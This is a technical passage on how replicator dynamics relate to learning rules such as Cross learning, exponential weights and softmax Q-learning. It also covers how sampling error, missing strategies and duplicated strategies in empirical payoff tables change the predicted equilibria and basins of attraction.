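The average change is −0.075α. The replicator equation gives the same answer. Cooperating earns 0.3 and the learner's average is 0.45, so the rate of change is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.45) = −0.075. Mutual cooperation makes the learner more cooperative, but successful defection makes it less cooperative by a larger amount. If two such learners start at 50 percent cooperation with $\alpha=0.01$, the equation predicts that they will reach 1 percent after about 2,000 rounds.

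### Small steps and a finite stretch of time

The calculation above gives only the average change. An actual learner plays one of the four rounds in the table and changes by the amount for that round. When the steps are small, the average is a good guide because the learner plays many rounds before its probabilities change much, and good and bad luck largely cancel. One unit of the equation's time corresponds to $1/\alpha$ rounds. As $\alpha$ decreases, the expected changes over that many rounds still add up to the same amount, while the typical random deviation shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\alpha}$.

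According to the theorem as Garrido-Merchán states it, the learner's path converges to the replicator path over any fixed, finite stretch of time as $\alpha$ goes to zero, with time measured in units of $1/\alpha$ rounds. The theorem does not guarantee where a learner with a fixed step size ends up.

The replicator equation can mispredict what a single learner does. Suppose that both actions always pay 0.5 and that a learner starts by picking the first with probability 0.7. The equation keeps this probability at 0.7 forever, since neither action earns more than the average. The learner's actual probability, however, moves up or down after every round. These changes average out to zero, but they shrink toward zero only as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The learner therefore has a 70 percent chance of ending up always picking the first action and a 30 percent chance of always picking the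 second.

The time to lock-in follows from the product $x(1-x)$, which is largest when the learner is equally likely to pick either action and zero when it always picks the same one. On average, each round multiplies the product by $1-\alpha^2r^2$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $r=0.5$, it halves about every 28,000 rounds, or 280 units of the equation's time. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the number of rounds in each unit but quadruples the number needed for lock-in. Smaller steps therefore keep the equation reliable for longer, but not indefinitely.

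A learner can even lock into an action that always earns less than the alternative. With $\alpha=1$, as in Cross's original rule, and the rewards in the table, two learners that each start with a cooperation probability of one half have a 12 percent chance of cooperating in every round. Each round of mutual cooperation raises both probabilities so quickly that the learners may never defect. With $\alpha=0.1$, the chance is about three in a billion.

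### Other rules with the same limit

Cross learning is not the only route to the replicator equation. Under a rule called exponential weights, a player keeps a running total $y_i$ of what each action would have earned and picks action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{y_i}$. Taking logarithms gives $\log x_i=y_i-\log\sum_j e^{y_j}$. The total $y_i$ grows at rate $u_i$, and the last term grows at the rate of the average payoff, so

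$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i}=u_i-\sum_j x_ju_j$$

*On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) shows that, for this kind of learner, dominated actions still die out and strict Nash equilibria still attract, however noisy the payoff observations are. But the learner needs a payoff estimate for every action, including those it did not pick, whereas a Cross learner needs only the reward it received.

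Rules that approach the replicator dynamics as their steps shrink can behave very differently when steps are large. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare exponential weights with two population rules, reproduction in proportion to payoff and copying of better earners. They study congestion games, in which a choice pays less as more players make it. Reproduction converges to equilibrium at every step size. With large steps, copying can become unstable or chaotic, and exponential weights almost always does.

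The Chicken game from the previous section has a similar pattern. The half-and-half mix attracts the population at any step size under reproduction, but only at steps below 4 under copying or exponential weights. At a step of 5, a population that uses exponential weights alternates between about 14 and 86 percent cooperation.

Some learning rules differ from the replicator equation even when steps are tiny. Under best-response dynamics, players move towards the current best reply, however rare it is. *Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro, 2016) discusses a family of three-strategy games, built by Golman and Page, in which almost all starting mixes that reach a certain equilibrium under the replicator equation lead elsewhere under best-response dynamics. Castro proves that the equilibrium's two basins, the sets of starting mixes that lead to it under each rule, must overlap substantially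 if the game has an unstable equilibrium with every strategy in use and meets one further condition.

The running example has no such equilibrium, but the two rules can disagree there only when aggressive agents make up 74 to 78 percent of the population.

### Learners that keep exploring

Q-learning is a widely used reinforcement-learning method. For each action, the learner stores an estimate $Q_i$ of what the action pays, and it moves the estimate part of the way towards each new reward. A softmax rule turns the estimates into probabilities:

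$$x_i=\frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}}$$

The number $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta=0$ the learner picks at random, and at a very high $\beta$ it almost always picks the action with the highest estimate. At values in between, it keeps trying actions with lower estimates.

If every estimate approaches the action's true average payoff at the same rate, then $\dot Q_i=\alpha(u_i-Q_i)$. Combining this with the softmax rule gives the equation that Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, present for softmax Q-learning:

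$$\dot x_i=\alpha\beta x_i\bigl(u_i-\bar u\bigr)-\alpha x_i\Bigl(\log x_i-\sum_k x_k\log x_k\Bigr)$$

The first part is the replicator equation multiplied by $\alpha\beta$. The second is an entropy term, which pushes the probabilities towards an even spread. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so this term pushes up the probability of a rarely chosen action, and the rarer the action, the larger the push relative to its probability.

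In the one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the entropy term prevents cooperation from dying out. Suppose that two identical learners each cooperate with probability $x$. Cooperating then earns $1+x$ less than defecting, as in the previous section, and the two parts of the equation balance when

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x}=-\beta(1+x)$$

At $\beta=1$ the solution is $x\approx0.227$. The learners settle at about 23 percent cooperation, whereas the replicator equation predicts none.

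| Inverse temperature β | Cooperation at rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

The learners that cooperate 23 percent of the time do so only because the softmax rule keeps them trying both actions. Defecting would still earn each of them 1.23 more per round than cooperating. Their exploration raises the average payoff to 1.63 each, compared with the 1 they would each earn if they all always defected.

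This rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, since either learner could gain by defecting more often. It is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning* (2009) extends the softmax equation to actions on a continuous scale, such as prices, and also finds that the learners' rest point differs from the Nash equilibrium. In its examples, the difference shrinks to zero as the inverse temperature goes to infinity.

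The scale of the payoffs also affects the rest point of a softmax learner, but not the path of the replicator equation. Multiplying every payoff by 10 has the same effect on the rest point as multiplying $\beta$ by 10. With payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0, the learners at $\beta=1$ would cooperate in fewer than one round in 20,000. A report of how much such learners cooperate is therefore hard to interpret without both the temperature and the payoffs.

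In the limit of small steps, the equation is exact only for frequency-adjusted Q-learning. Plain Q-learning updates only the action just taken, so a learner that cooperates in one round out of ten updates its estimate for defecting nine times as often as its estimate for cooperating. The adjusted version compensates by taking larger steps for rarer actions. Both versions have the same rest points, because neither changes on average once every estimate is correct, but they can take different paths. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) model softmax learners that update incrementally, and they describe temporary cooperation, long-lasting states that eventually end, and oscillations.

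Exploration can also determine which of two attractors prevails over a very long time. Garrido-Merchán analyzes the stag hunt, in which two players earn 4 each if both hunt a stag, a lone stag hunter earns 1, and a hare hunter always earns 3. Under the replicator equation, a population with more than two thirds stag hunters moves to the better outcome, where everyone hunts stags, and stays there. Garrido-Merchán instead lets one player at a time revise its choice by a softmax rule. At $\beta=10$, both players hunt hares 99.995 percent of the time, wherever they started. Mistakes break up stag hunting more easily because a player loses only 1 by mistakenly abandoning the stag, compared with 2 for abandoning the hare.

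In the running example, the same process would favour cooperation, because a mistake costs more there than it does under mutual aggression.

### Two learners are two populations

Two learners have separate probabilities, so each counts as a population of its own, like the two roles in the trust game. If the first cooperates with probability $x$ and the second with probability $y$, a two-action game has the equations

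$$\dot x=x(1-x)\bigl[u_C(y)-u_D(y)\bigr],\qquad \dot y=y(1-y)\bigl[u_C(x)-u_D(x)\bigr]$$

The one-population equation is the special case $x=y$. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, it makes little difference whether the model uses one population or two. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so both learners end up defecting.

In Chicken it changes the outcome. With the payoffs of the previous section, the equations are

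$$\dot x=x(1-x)(1-2y),\qquad \dot y=y(1-y)(1-2x)$$

A single population settles at half cooperation, but two learners stay there only if they start exactly alike. If $x$ is slightly above one half and $y$ slightly below, the first learner faces an opponent that defects more than half the time, so cooperating pays more and $x$ rises. The second faces an opponent that cooperates more than half the time, so defecting pays more and $y$ falls. Starting from 51 and 49 percent, the learners reach 99 and 1 percent after about 11 units of time. The cooperator then earns 1 per round and the defector earns 4.

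Under the two-population replicator equation, a rest point where both players mix can never be an attractor. Each player's payoffs there depend only on the other's probabilities, so a small change in a player's own probability creates no force that pulls it back. The rest point can be unstable, as in Chicken, or have loops around it.

Garrido-Merchán uses hawk-dove, a version of Chicken in which two hawks earn −1 each, two doves earn 1 each, and a hawk facing a dove earns 2 while the dove earns 0. The stable mix is half hawks and half doves, and Garrido-Merchán concludes that a training population of self-interested agents will settle there. That holds for a single population, but two separate learners would end up as one hawk and one dove, because the payoff differences are the same as in the Chicken game above.

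Exploration can restore the even mix. When two softmax Q-learners play this Chicken game, it is stable for each to cooperate half the time as long as $\beta$ is below 2. At $\beta=4$ they split into roles again, and one cooperates about 98 percent of the time while the other cooperates about 2 percent.

When a game has two attractors, the outcome for two learners depends on where both start. In the running example, where the choice is between the cooperative and aggressive strategies, cooperation spreads in a single population if its share starts above 22.2 percent. With two learners, if one starts with a 10 percent probability of cooperation, the other must start above about 39 percent for both to end up cooperating. Below that, the more cooperative learner turns aggressive before its partner has changed enough.

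In rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses, two learners that choose moves with the same probabilities always earn zero on average. Their reward curve stays flat even while those probabilities keep cycling, and Garrido-Merchán warns that a researcher could mistake this for the end of learning. The recommended check is exploitability, which measures how much an opponent could gain by playing the best reply to the current policy.

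The same work shows that moderate step sizes can turn the loops into outward spirals. When two exponential-weights learners start near equal probabilities and use a step of 0.1, the first learner's probability of playing rock goes from 0.40 to 0.14 over 2,000 steps.

### What a share of one half can hide

A population in which half of all moves are cooperative could consist of agents that each cooperate half the time, or of equal numbers of agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect. If agents meet once at random, both populations produce mutual cooperation in a quarter of encounters and mutual defection in another quarter. A researcher has to watch the same agents over several rounds to tell the two populations apart.

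The difference matters if the agents learn. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, study a large population of Cross learners and describe its state by the whole distribution of mixed strategies among the agents, not just by the average. With two actions, let $\bar x$ be the average probability of cooperation and $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ its variance across agents. Averaging the Cross rule over the population gives

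$$\dot{\bar x}=\bigl[\bar x(1-\bar x)-\operatorname{Var}(x)\bigr](u_C-u_D)$$

If all agents have the same probability, the variance is zero and the formula is the ordinary replicator equation. If the population is split between pure cooperators and pure defectors, the variance equals $\bar x(1-\bar x)$ and nothing changes, because each agent keeps repeating its own action and the reward only reinforces it. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) makes the same point about Cross learners in a game where defecting always gives a higher reward. Such a population usually moves to defection, but it stops changing once every agent's probability has reached 0 or 1.

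When a population is split evenly between pure cooperators and pure defectors, operators who copy see that the defectors earn more and replace the cooperators with them, so the share of cooperation falls at the full speed of the replicator equation. If the agents learn instead, the same share in the same game can be permanent.

In a related result, *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) finds that a strategy that is never a best reply can persist under the replicator equation if players inherit only pure strategies, but not if they can also inherit mixed strategies.

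### Games whose state changes

In the games so far, the same payoffs apply in every round. In many tasks for learned agents, actions also change the state of the environment, as when harvesting today leaves less to harvest tomorrow. A learner then needs separate action probabilities for each state, and the value of an action depends on both the immediate reward and the state it leads to.

In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019) derive equations for such learners by separating playing from learning. The agents first play a batch of $K$ rounds without changing their behaviour. For each action in each state, they then average the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between a value estimate based on new experience and the old estimate, and use this average to update their action probabilities.

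As $K$ goes to infinity, chance disappears from the average. What remains is the exact expectation over the other agents' actions and the changes of state, and the update becomes

$$x_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;x(a\mid s)\,e^{\alpha\beta D(s,a)}$$

Here $x(a\mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $D(s,a)$ is the expected temporal-difference error. Börgers and Sarin removed chance by making each update tiny. Barfuss and colleagues keep the updates finite in size and instead base each one on unlimited experience.

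They apply the method to Q-learning, SARSA and actor-critic learning. SARSA is a variant of Q-learning that values the next state by the action the agent actually takes there, and actor-critic learning stores separate estimates for states and actions. For Q-learning and SARSA, but not for actor-critic learning, $D$ includes the entropy term from the softmax equation. With one state, the actor-critic update reduces to exponential weights, so small steps again give the replicator equation.

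The learners can behave in more complicated ways when there are several states. Barfuss and colleagues study a two-state version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The players swap roles when the state changes, and only the first player's actions can change the state. With a learning rate of 0.02 and little weight on future rewards, the Q-learners settle at equal probabilities after about 600 steps, while the actor-critic learners appear to move chaotically.

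At a learning rate of 0.8, the Q-learners cycle, while the actor-critic learners stop at a point where the first player keeps the game in one state and wins every round. The second player would gain by switching, but the large learning steps have driven its probability of the better action to zero. Each update multiplies that probability by some factor, so it stays at zero. This happens even without randomness in the learning.

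Assuming an infinite batch also limits what these equations can predict. Real learners update from a few rounds or a few thousand, and the randomness that remains can move them between attractors. Barfuss and colleagues leave the comparison with such learners to later work.

### Learners that remember earlier rounds

A fixed menu of strategies can be long. The menu in *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2024) contains every deterministic strategy with a limited memory. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player that remembers one round can face five situations: the opening and the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With two actions in each situation, there are 2⁵ = 32 strategies. A memory of two rounds gives 2,097,152 strategies, and a memory of three gives about 4 × 10²⁵.

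The players adjust their weights on this menu by what the paper calls $q$-replicator dynamics, where $q$ is a parameter unrelated to Q-learning. Setting $q=0$ gives gradient ascent, in which each player changes its probabilities in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. Setting $q=1$ gives a step-by-step version of the replicator equation.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that every strict equilibrium of the limited-memory game has a basin of attraction, for any $q \ge 0$. They call an equilibrium strict if any deviation that changes the observed play makes the deviating player worse off. The result holds in the long run because the steps shrink as learning goes on. Players who don't know the game can estimate the direction of improvement from their own rewards, and they still converge with a probability that the researcher can bring as close to 1 as desired by making the steps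 smaller.

Combining this theorem with the folk theorem for repeated games gives the paper's main result. The folk theorem says that patient players can sustain almost any feasible average payoffs in equilibrium by punishing anyone who deviates, provided that each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 1 by always defecting. With enough patience and memory, some attractors are therefore close to full cooperation, with 3 each, and others are close to full defection, with 1 each. Other attractors have unequal average payoffs, such as 3.8 and 1.8 when both players cooperate in three rounds out of five and only the first player defects in the other two.

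The theorem thus shows that independent learners can reach cooperation, but not that they are likely to. It guarantees convergence only from starting points close enough to the equilibrium, and it does not specify the required distance. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues mention a game whose only Nash equilibrium is strict, but where the continuous replicator equation fails to reach that equilibrium from outside a small neighbourhood.

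The learners may also converge to a pattern of behaviour without settling on one strategy. Suppose one player always defects. Its partner could always defect too, or defect first and then play tit-for-tat, and the observed moves would be the same. But only the tit-for-tat partner would respond to a switch to cooperation by cooperating. As on the neutral edges in the previous section, rewards from ordinary play cannot distinguish the two strategies.

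The theorem's learners can adjust the weight of each strategy separately. A neural network has far fewer parameters than the 4 × 10²⁵ strategies, and changing one parameter can alter its response to many different histories at once. A training step that makes the network more forgiving after one kind of defection may also make it easier to exploit after another. Its basins of attraction therefore need not match those of the theorem's learners, even in the same game.

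## How errors and omissions in the payoff table change the flow

The theorems about populations and learners assume the payoffs are known. In practice, a researcher estimates them by averaging over a limited number of matches, and only for the strategies included in the table. Errors in these estimates can create or remove an attractor, and so can the choice of strategies to include.

### From errors in the entries to errors in the equilibrium

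Tuyls and colleagues prove that if every entry in the measured table is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average payoff, then any mix $x$ that is a Nash equilibrium of that table is a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the true game. This means that nobody can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from $x$ in the true game.

The proof has three steps. Let $u_i(x)$ be the true expected payoff of strategy $i$ against the mix $x$, and let $\bar u(x)$ be the true average payoff. Let $\hat u_i(x)$ and $\hat u(x)$ be the same two quantities computed from the measured table.

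1. An expected payoff is a weighted average of entries, so its error is at most $\varepsilon$. Therefore $u_i(x)\le\hat u_i(x)+\varepsilon$.
2. Because $x$ is an equilibrium of the measured table, no strategy earns more than the average there. Therefore $\hat u_i(x)\le\hat u(x)$.
3. The average payoff is also a weighted average of entries. Therefore $\hat u(x)\le\bar u(x)+\varepsilon$.

Together these give $u_i(x)-\bar u(x)\le 2\varepsilon$ for every strategy $i$.

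Conversely, every equilibrium of the true game is a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the measured table, as Wellman and colleagues note. A researcher who lists all the table's $2\varepsilon$-equilibria will therefore miss none of the true equilibria, but the list may include false ones. Wellman and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated auction games, each with 27 combinations of bidding strategies. With 100 samples per combination, many approximate equilibria of the measured games were false, but their number fell steadily as the samples increased to 1,000.

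### How many matches a given accuracy takes

Suppose payoffs lie in a range of width $c$ and a researcher averages $n$ independent matches. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2/c^2)$. The factor of 2 is needed because the average can be too high or too low.

If the table has $K$ independently measured entries, the probability that all of them are within $\varepsilon$ is at least

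$$\bigl(1-2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/c^2}\bigr)^K$$

Setting this equal to the desired confidence $1-\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{c^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{1-(1-\delta)^{1/K}}$$

Tuyls and colleagues print the formula for payoffs between 0 and 1 with a 1 in place of the 2 inside the logarithm. This is a slip, since the figure they report for Leduc poker includes the 2.

Leduc poker is a small version of poker with six cards. The payoff table has three trained strategies for each player, so it has nine cells with two payoffs each, or 18 entries. Payoffs range from −13 to 13. The published number of samples needed for an accuracy of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence is about 886,000 per entry, but the formula as printed gives about 793,000.

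With 100 samples per entry, Tuyls and colleagues report that the confidence is guaranteed only to exceed $10^{-8}$. Even that overstates the guarantee, because Hoeffding's upper bound on the probability of error for a single entry is then almost 2, and any bound above 1 is uninformative.

However, an accuracy of 0.05 is stricter than the main conclusion requires. At the table's only pure equilibrium, the smallest loss from deviating is 0.45, so errors below 0.225 would leave the equilibrium in place. Reaching that accuracy would take about 44,000 samples per entry, still far more than 100.

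The same paper applies the bound to three versions of AlphaGo. Each version combined two of three components: a policy network that proposes moves, a value network that judges positions, and rollouts, which are quick simulated games. The pairs had played 63, 65 and 133 games. With $\varepsilon=0.15$, the probability that all three measured win rates are accurate enough is at least

$$0.883\times0.893\times0.995=0.78$$

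The version with rollouts and a policy network is the equilibrium of the measured table. The lemma then gives 78 percent confidence that switching to any other version would raise the win rate by at most 0.30. A version wins half its games against itself, so the lemma alone does not rule out a rival that wins 80 percent of its games against the supposed equilibrium.

The version with value and policy networks won 39 percent of its games against the equilibrium version. If the error is at most 15 percentage points, its true win rate could be as high as 54 percent, so 65 games are too few to determine which version is stronger at this level of accuracy.

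### An accurate equilibrium with the wrong attractor

The lemma limits how much a player could gain by deviating, but it does not determine where a population will go. In the running example, an aggressive strategy earns 1.81 against another aggressive one, while the alternatives earn 1.55. Suppose the true value of the 1.81 entry were 1.54. A player in an all-aggressive population could then gain only 0.01 by deviating, so the population would still be very close to an equilibrium. But a few cooperative newcomers would spread, slowly at first, until everyone earned 3.00.

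The aggressive attractor therefore depends on a gap of 0.26. If both entries are accurate to within 0.13, the sign of the gap is correct. Payoffs per round range from 0 to 5, and the table has nine entries, so for 95 percent confidence the formula gives

$$n=\frac{25}{2\times0.13^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{1-0.95^{1/9}}\approx4{,}300$$

independent matches per entry.

This number is for the worst case, in which payoffs vary as much as possible. Wellman and colleagues describe an alternative, based on Bennett's inequality, that uses the variance of the payoffs as well as their range. If the average payoff in a match had a standard deviation of 1 point, about 850 matches per entry would be enough.

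A researcher who is sure of the sign of the gap still knows little about the size of the basin. When only the cooperative and aggressive attitudes are present, cooperation needs an initial share of at least 22.2 percent (0.26/1.17). If each of the four entries can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, this threshold can be off by up to $2\varepsilon/1.17$ in either direction.

| Largest error in an entry | Independent matches per entry | Possible threshold for cooperation |
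|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 4,300 | 0% to 44% |
| 0.05 | 29,000 | 14% to 31% |
| 0.02 | 183,000 | 19% to 26% |

### Thousands of matches, 25 strategies

Willis and colleagues played more than 4,300 matches for each entry in the payoff table. They ran 20 tournaments with 75 strategies, 25 for each attitude, and every strategy met every other in each tournament. This gave 12,500 matches between aggressive and cooperative strategies, and 6,000 among the aggressive ones.

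These matches are not independent samples of what ChatGPT-4o would write. Without random errors in the moves, two strategies that do not randomise play the same match in all 20 tournaments. Pairs also share strategies, so if one of the 25 aggressive programs is unusual, it affects all 25 of its pairings with cooperative programs.

Suppose the average payoffs of individual programs against aggressive opponents have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each attitude. An average over 25 programs then has a standard error of 0.1, and the gap between two attitudes has a standard error of about 0.14. A 95 percent interval for the gap of 0.26 would run from about −0.02 to 0.54. More matches between the same programs would not narrow this interval. The opponents add further uncertainty because there are only 25 of them too.

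The table can still be very accurate for these 75 programs. The uncertainty matters when someone uses the table to predict what will happen if users ask the model for new strategies, as they would in a real population. That prediction requires more written strategies rather than more matches.

### Missing strategies

Playing more matches cannot correct for a strategy that is missing from the payoff table. Tuyls and colleagues compared a version of AlphaGo that used only the value network with one that used only the policy network. The value version beats the policy version, so a population of these two ends up using only the value version.

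They then added Zen, an older commercial Go program. Zen beats the value version but loses to the policy version, so the three programs form a cycle, and the population circles a mixed equilibrium instead of settling. The paths are closed loops because one program's win is always the other's loss. If a researcher estimated the two programs' payoffs in each match-up from separate games, sampling errors alone would usually turn the loops into inward or outward spirals.

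Adding the full version of AlphaGo, with all three components, would end the cycle. In a game with only wins and losses, the population's average payoff is always one half. The full version beats every other program in the data, so it always earns more than the average and takes over from any starting mix that includes it. The same match results thus lead to a takeover by the value version, an endless cycle, or a takeover by the full version, depending on which rows the researcher includes.

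Individual entries can also be missing, especially in games with many players, where simulating every combination of strategies takes too much computation. Wellman and colleagues describe how to reason with such a table. A candidate equilibrium is refuted if any measured deviation from it earns more than the allowed tolerance. It is confirmed only after the researcher has measured every deviation to the other strategies under study and found none that does. Until then, a candidate that has not been refuted remains unconfirmed, and the next simulations should test the deviations not yet measured. Even a confirmed equilibrium can fail when a new strategy is added, as the all-value population did with the addition of Zen.

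### Copies of the same strategy

Adding an exact copy of a strategy does not change the replicator equation in any important way. The copies earn the same payoff and grow at the same rate, so their combined share changes just as the original's would have from the same starting share. But researchers often start the population with equal shares for every row, which gives a copied strategy a larger combined share at the start.

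In the running example, suppose the table has several identical aggressive rows, one cooperative row and one neutral row. When the cooperative and neutral shares are equal, aggression takes over if its total share starts above about 75.9 percent. If every row starts with an equal share, six aggressive rows put aggression at 6/8, or 75 percent, and the population ends in cooperation. Adding a seventh raises aggression's starting share to 7/9, or 77.8 percent, and aggression takes over even though the payoffs are the same.

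Reporting the size of each basin does not avoid the problem, because the size depends on the number of rows too.

| Rows in the table | Share of starting mixes that lead to all-aggressive |
|---|---|
| One aggressive, one cooperative | 22% |
| One aggressive, one cooperative, one neutral | 6% |
| Seven aggressive, one cooperative, one neutral | about 61% |

The first two lines matter most in practice. The neutral row is nearly identical to the cooperative one, yet including it cuts the apparent risk of an aggressive outcome from 22 to 6 percent. The threshold for aggression is safer to report because it is roughly three quarters of the population in all three tables.

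Copies also distort simple rankings. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) filled a population with strategies that mix the three moves in a version of rock-paper-scissors. Rock had the highest average payoff when they drew the strategies evenly, but scissors did when most strategies were close to paper. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), adding eight near-copies to a set of eight agents generally increased the errors in the estimated ranking of the original eight.

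### Many policies under one label

A row may also stand for many different policies. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) makes each row a "style of play" that covers many policies. Similarly, Willis and colleagues have each agent draw one of the 25 strategies for its attitude at random before each match. They did this to prevent selection among the strategies within an attitude and to describe the typical behaviour that a prompt produces. But they also observe that some of these strategies perform considerably better than others. If users copied individual programs, the better ones would spread within each attitude, and the averages in the table would change.

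This can reverse the prediction. Suppose that a researcher takes García and Traulsen's game and puts equal numbers of "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat under the label "cooperative". On average, the label earns 0.45 per round against defectors, who earn 2.65 against it. Cooperators earn 3 among themselves and defectors earn 1, so the threshold for cooperation is

$$\frac{1-0.45}{(3-2.65)+(1-0.45)}=0.61$$

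A population that starts with half defectors and half "cooperative" agents is below this threshold, so the two-row table predicts that everyone will defect.

When the two kinds of cooperator have separate rows, the same population starts with 25 percent tit-for-tat, well above the 5.6 percent that tit-for-tat needs to grow, and the defectors eventually die out. The two-row table doesn't show this because it puts both kinds of cooperator under one label, which keeps them in equal proportions.

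Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, reduce this problem by drawing individual policies from each category and building many separate tables. The categories are based on how well a policy cooperates with its training partner and how well it does against an opponent that plays the best reply to it. In their prisoner's dilemma example, "always cooperate" shares a category with "win-stay, lose-shift", which keeps its move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Both cooperate with their training partners, and defectors can exploit both. Since one table may contain the first policy and another the second, the researcher can compare tables to see how much the result depends on the draw. A table still shows selection between two policies in the same category only if it has rows for both.

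### Redrawing the flow from resampled data

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty from the data already collected. The researcher draws a new data set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then computes a new payoff table and flow, and repeats the procedure many times.

Wellman and colleagues give an example from a small auction with 20 samples per table entry. A bound based on Bennett's inequality guaranteed only that the payoffs were accurate to within about 5.63. From 50 bootstrap resamples of the table, they estimated that a player could gain 0.24 on average by deviating from the measured equilibrium, and at most 0.72 with 95 percent confidence. The true gain was 0.01. The bootstrap estimates are much tighter than the bound, but they are not guaranteed to hold.

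What to resample matters more than how many times to resample it. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language-model agents in games, resamples the match records for each ordered pair of agents 500 times. This is suitable when the agents are fixed. It would greatly understate the uncertainty about what a model will write next, because it treats the existing strategies as the only possible ones.

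*A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) deals with the same problem for training algorithms. The same algorithm can produce very different agents from different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events in training. Li and Wellman therefore train each algorithm with several seeds, resample the seeds, rebuild the table and report the distribution of the results. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) similarly resamples repeated simulations, first whole runs and then the agents within each run.

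For the running example, this would mean drawing 25 strategies per attitude with replacement from the original 25 and recalculating all nine entries. The researcher could then report the fraction of tables in which the all-aggressive population is an attractor, along with the range of thresholds. A strategy drawn twice would sometimes play its own copy, and the researcher would have to run those matches because the tournaments don't include them.

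Resampling should be done on the payoffs, not on the differences between them. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (2026) points out that payoff differences are generally correlated, and that drawing them independently loses this correlation. In the running example, aggression's advantages over the cooperative and neutral attitudes both depend on the entry of 1.81, so if that entry is too high, both advantages are too large.

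Resampling has limits when a small change in payoffs can make the outcome jump. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), a study of AI buyers in a simulated market, resamples complete games 1,000 times and solves each resampled game. Because the solutions can change abruptly, the paper calls its ranges "empirical sensitivity intervals" and does not claim that they contain the true value with a known probability. Likewise, in a flow with two attractors, an average final share of 40 percent cooperation could mean that 40 percent of the resampled tables lead to full cooperation and the rest to none, so the researcher should report the two outcomes separately.

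Resampling also shows where further matches would help. *α-Rank* (2019) ranks agents by how much time an evolving population would spend with each in the long run. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) found that noise in match outcomes strongly affects these rankings, and gives algorithms that concentrate on the most informative match-ups. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) chooses each new match by how much it should reveal about the ranking. In the running example, extra matches should go to the three entries against aggressive opponents, since those entries determine whether the bad attractor exists.

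### Adding best responses

None of these methods can find a strategy that is missing from the data. One way to search for missing strategies is to train a new agent against the current equilibrium mix, add that agent to the table and solve the table again. Policy-space response oracles, the method that produced the Leduc poker strategies, does this repeatedly.

In the running example, the researcher can test the all-aggressive population by looking for a strategy that earns more than 1.81 against aggressive opponents. If one exists, the population is no longer an attractor. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the training may have missed a good reply. The search also reveals weaknesses only in the mix that the new agent trained against, so the researcher would need to repeat it at other mixes, including those near the boundary between basins, to get a picture of the whole flow.

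### Ratings that ignore copies

Marris and colleagues offer a rating that does not change when someone adds copies or mixtures of existing strategies. Earlier ratings with this property worked only for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The new method also covers games with more players and games in which everyone can gain.

The method rates strategies using a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that may coordinate the players' choices. No player can gain by ignoring the plan and committing to one strategy in advance, so a strategy's rating, which is the gain from committing to it, is never positive. Since there may be many such plans, the method finds one that makes the largest gain as low as possible, fixes the ratings this determines, and repeats the procedure for the remaining strategies. Adding copies of a strategy allows more plans but does not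 change the possible gains, so the ratings stay the same.

In the running example, the chosen plan is for both players to be aggressive 78 percent of the time and cooperative 22 percent of the time. A player who commits to aggression loses 0.91 whenever the plan is for both to cooperate, or 0.202 on average. A player who commits to cooperation loses 0.26 whenever the plan is for both to be aggressive, which also averages 0.202. Committing to the neutral attitude loses slightly more, 0.204 on average. Aggression and cooperation therefore get the same rating, although a population that starts with equal shares of the three attitudes would end up cooperating.

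## Simulated simple learners compared with the predicted path

A learner can leave the predicted path even when the payoff table is exact. The theorems that connect learning with the replicator equation assume tiny steps or unlimited experience between updates, but real learners take larger steps and update from limited experience. Several researchers have therefore simulated learners with ordinary settings and compared their paths with the deterministic path for the same game.

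Many of these simulations use batches like those of Barfuss and colleagues, but of a finite size $N$. Two players observe each other's moves for $N$ rounds before each update, so with $N=1$ they update after every round. Larger batches reduce the effect of chance on each update.

### Small deviations in the one-round dilemma

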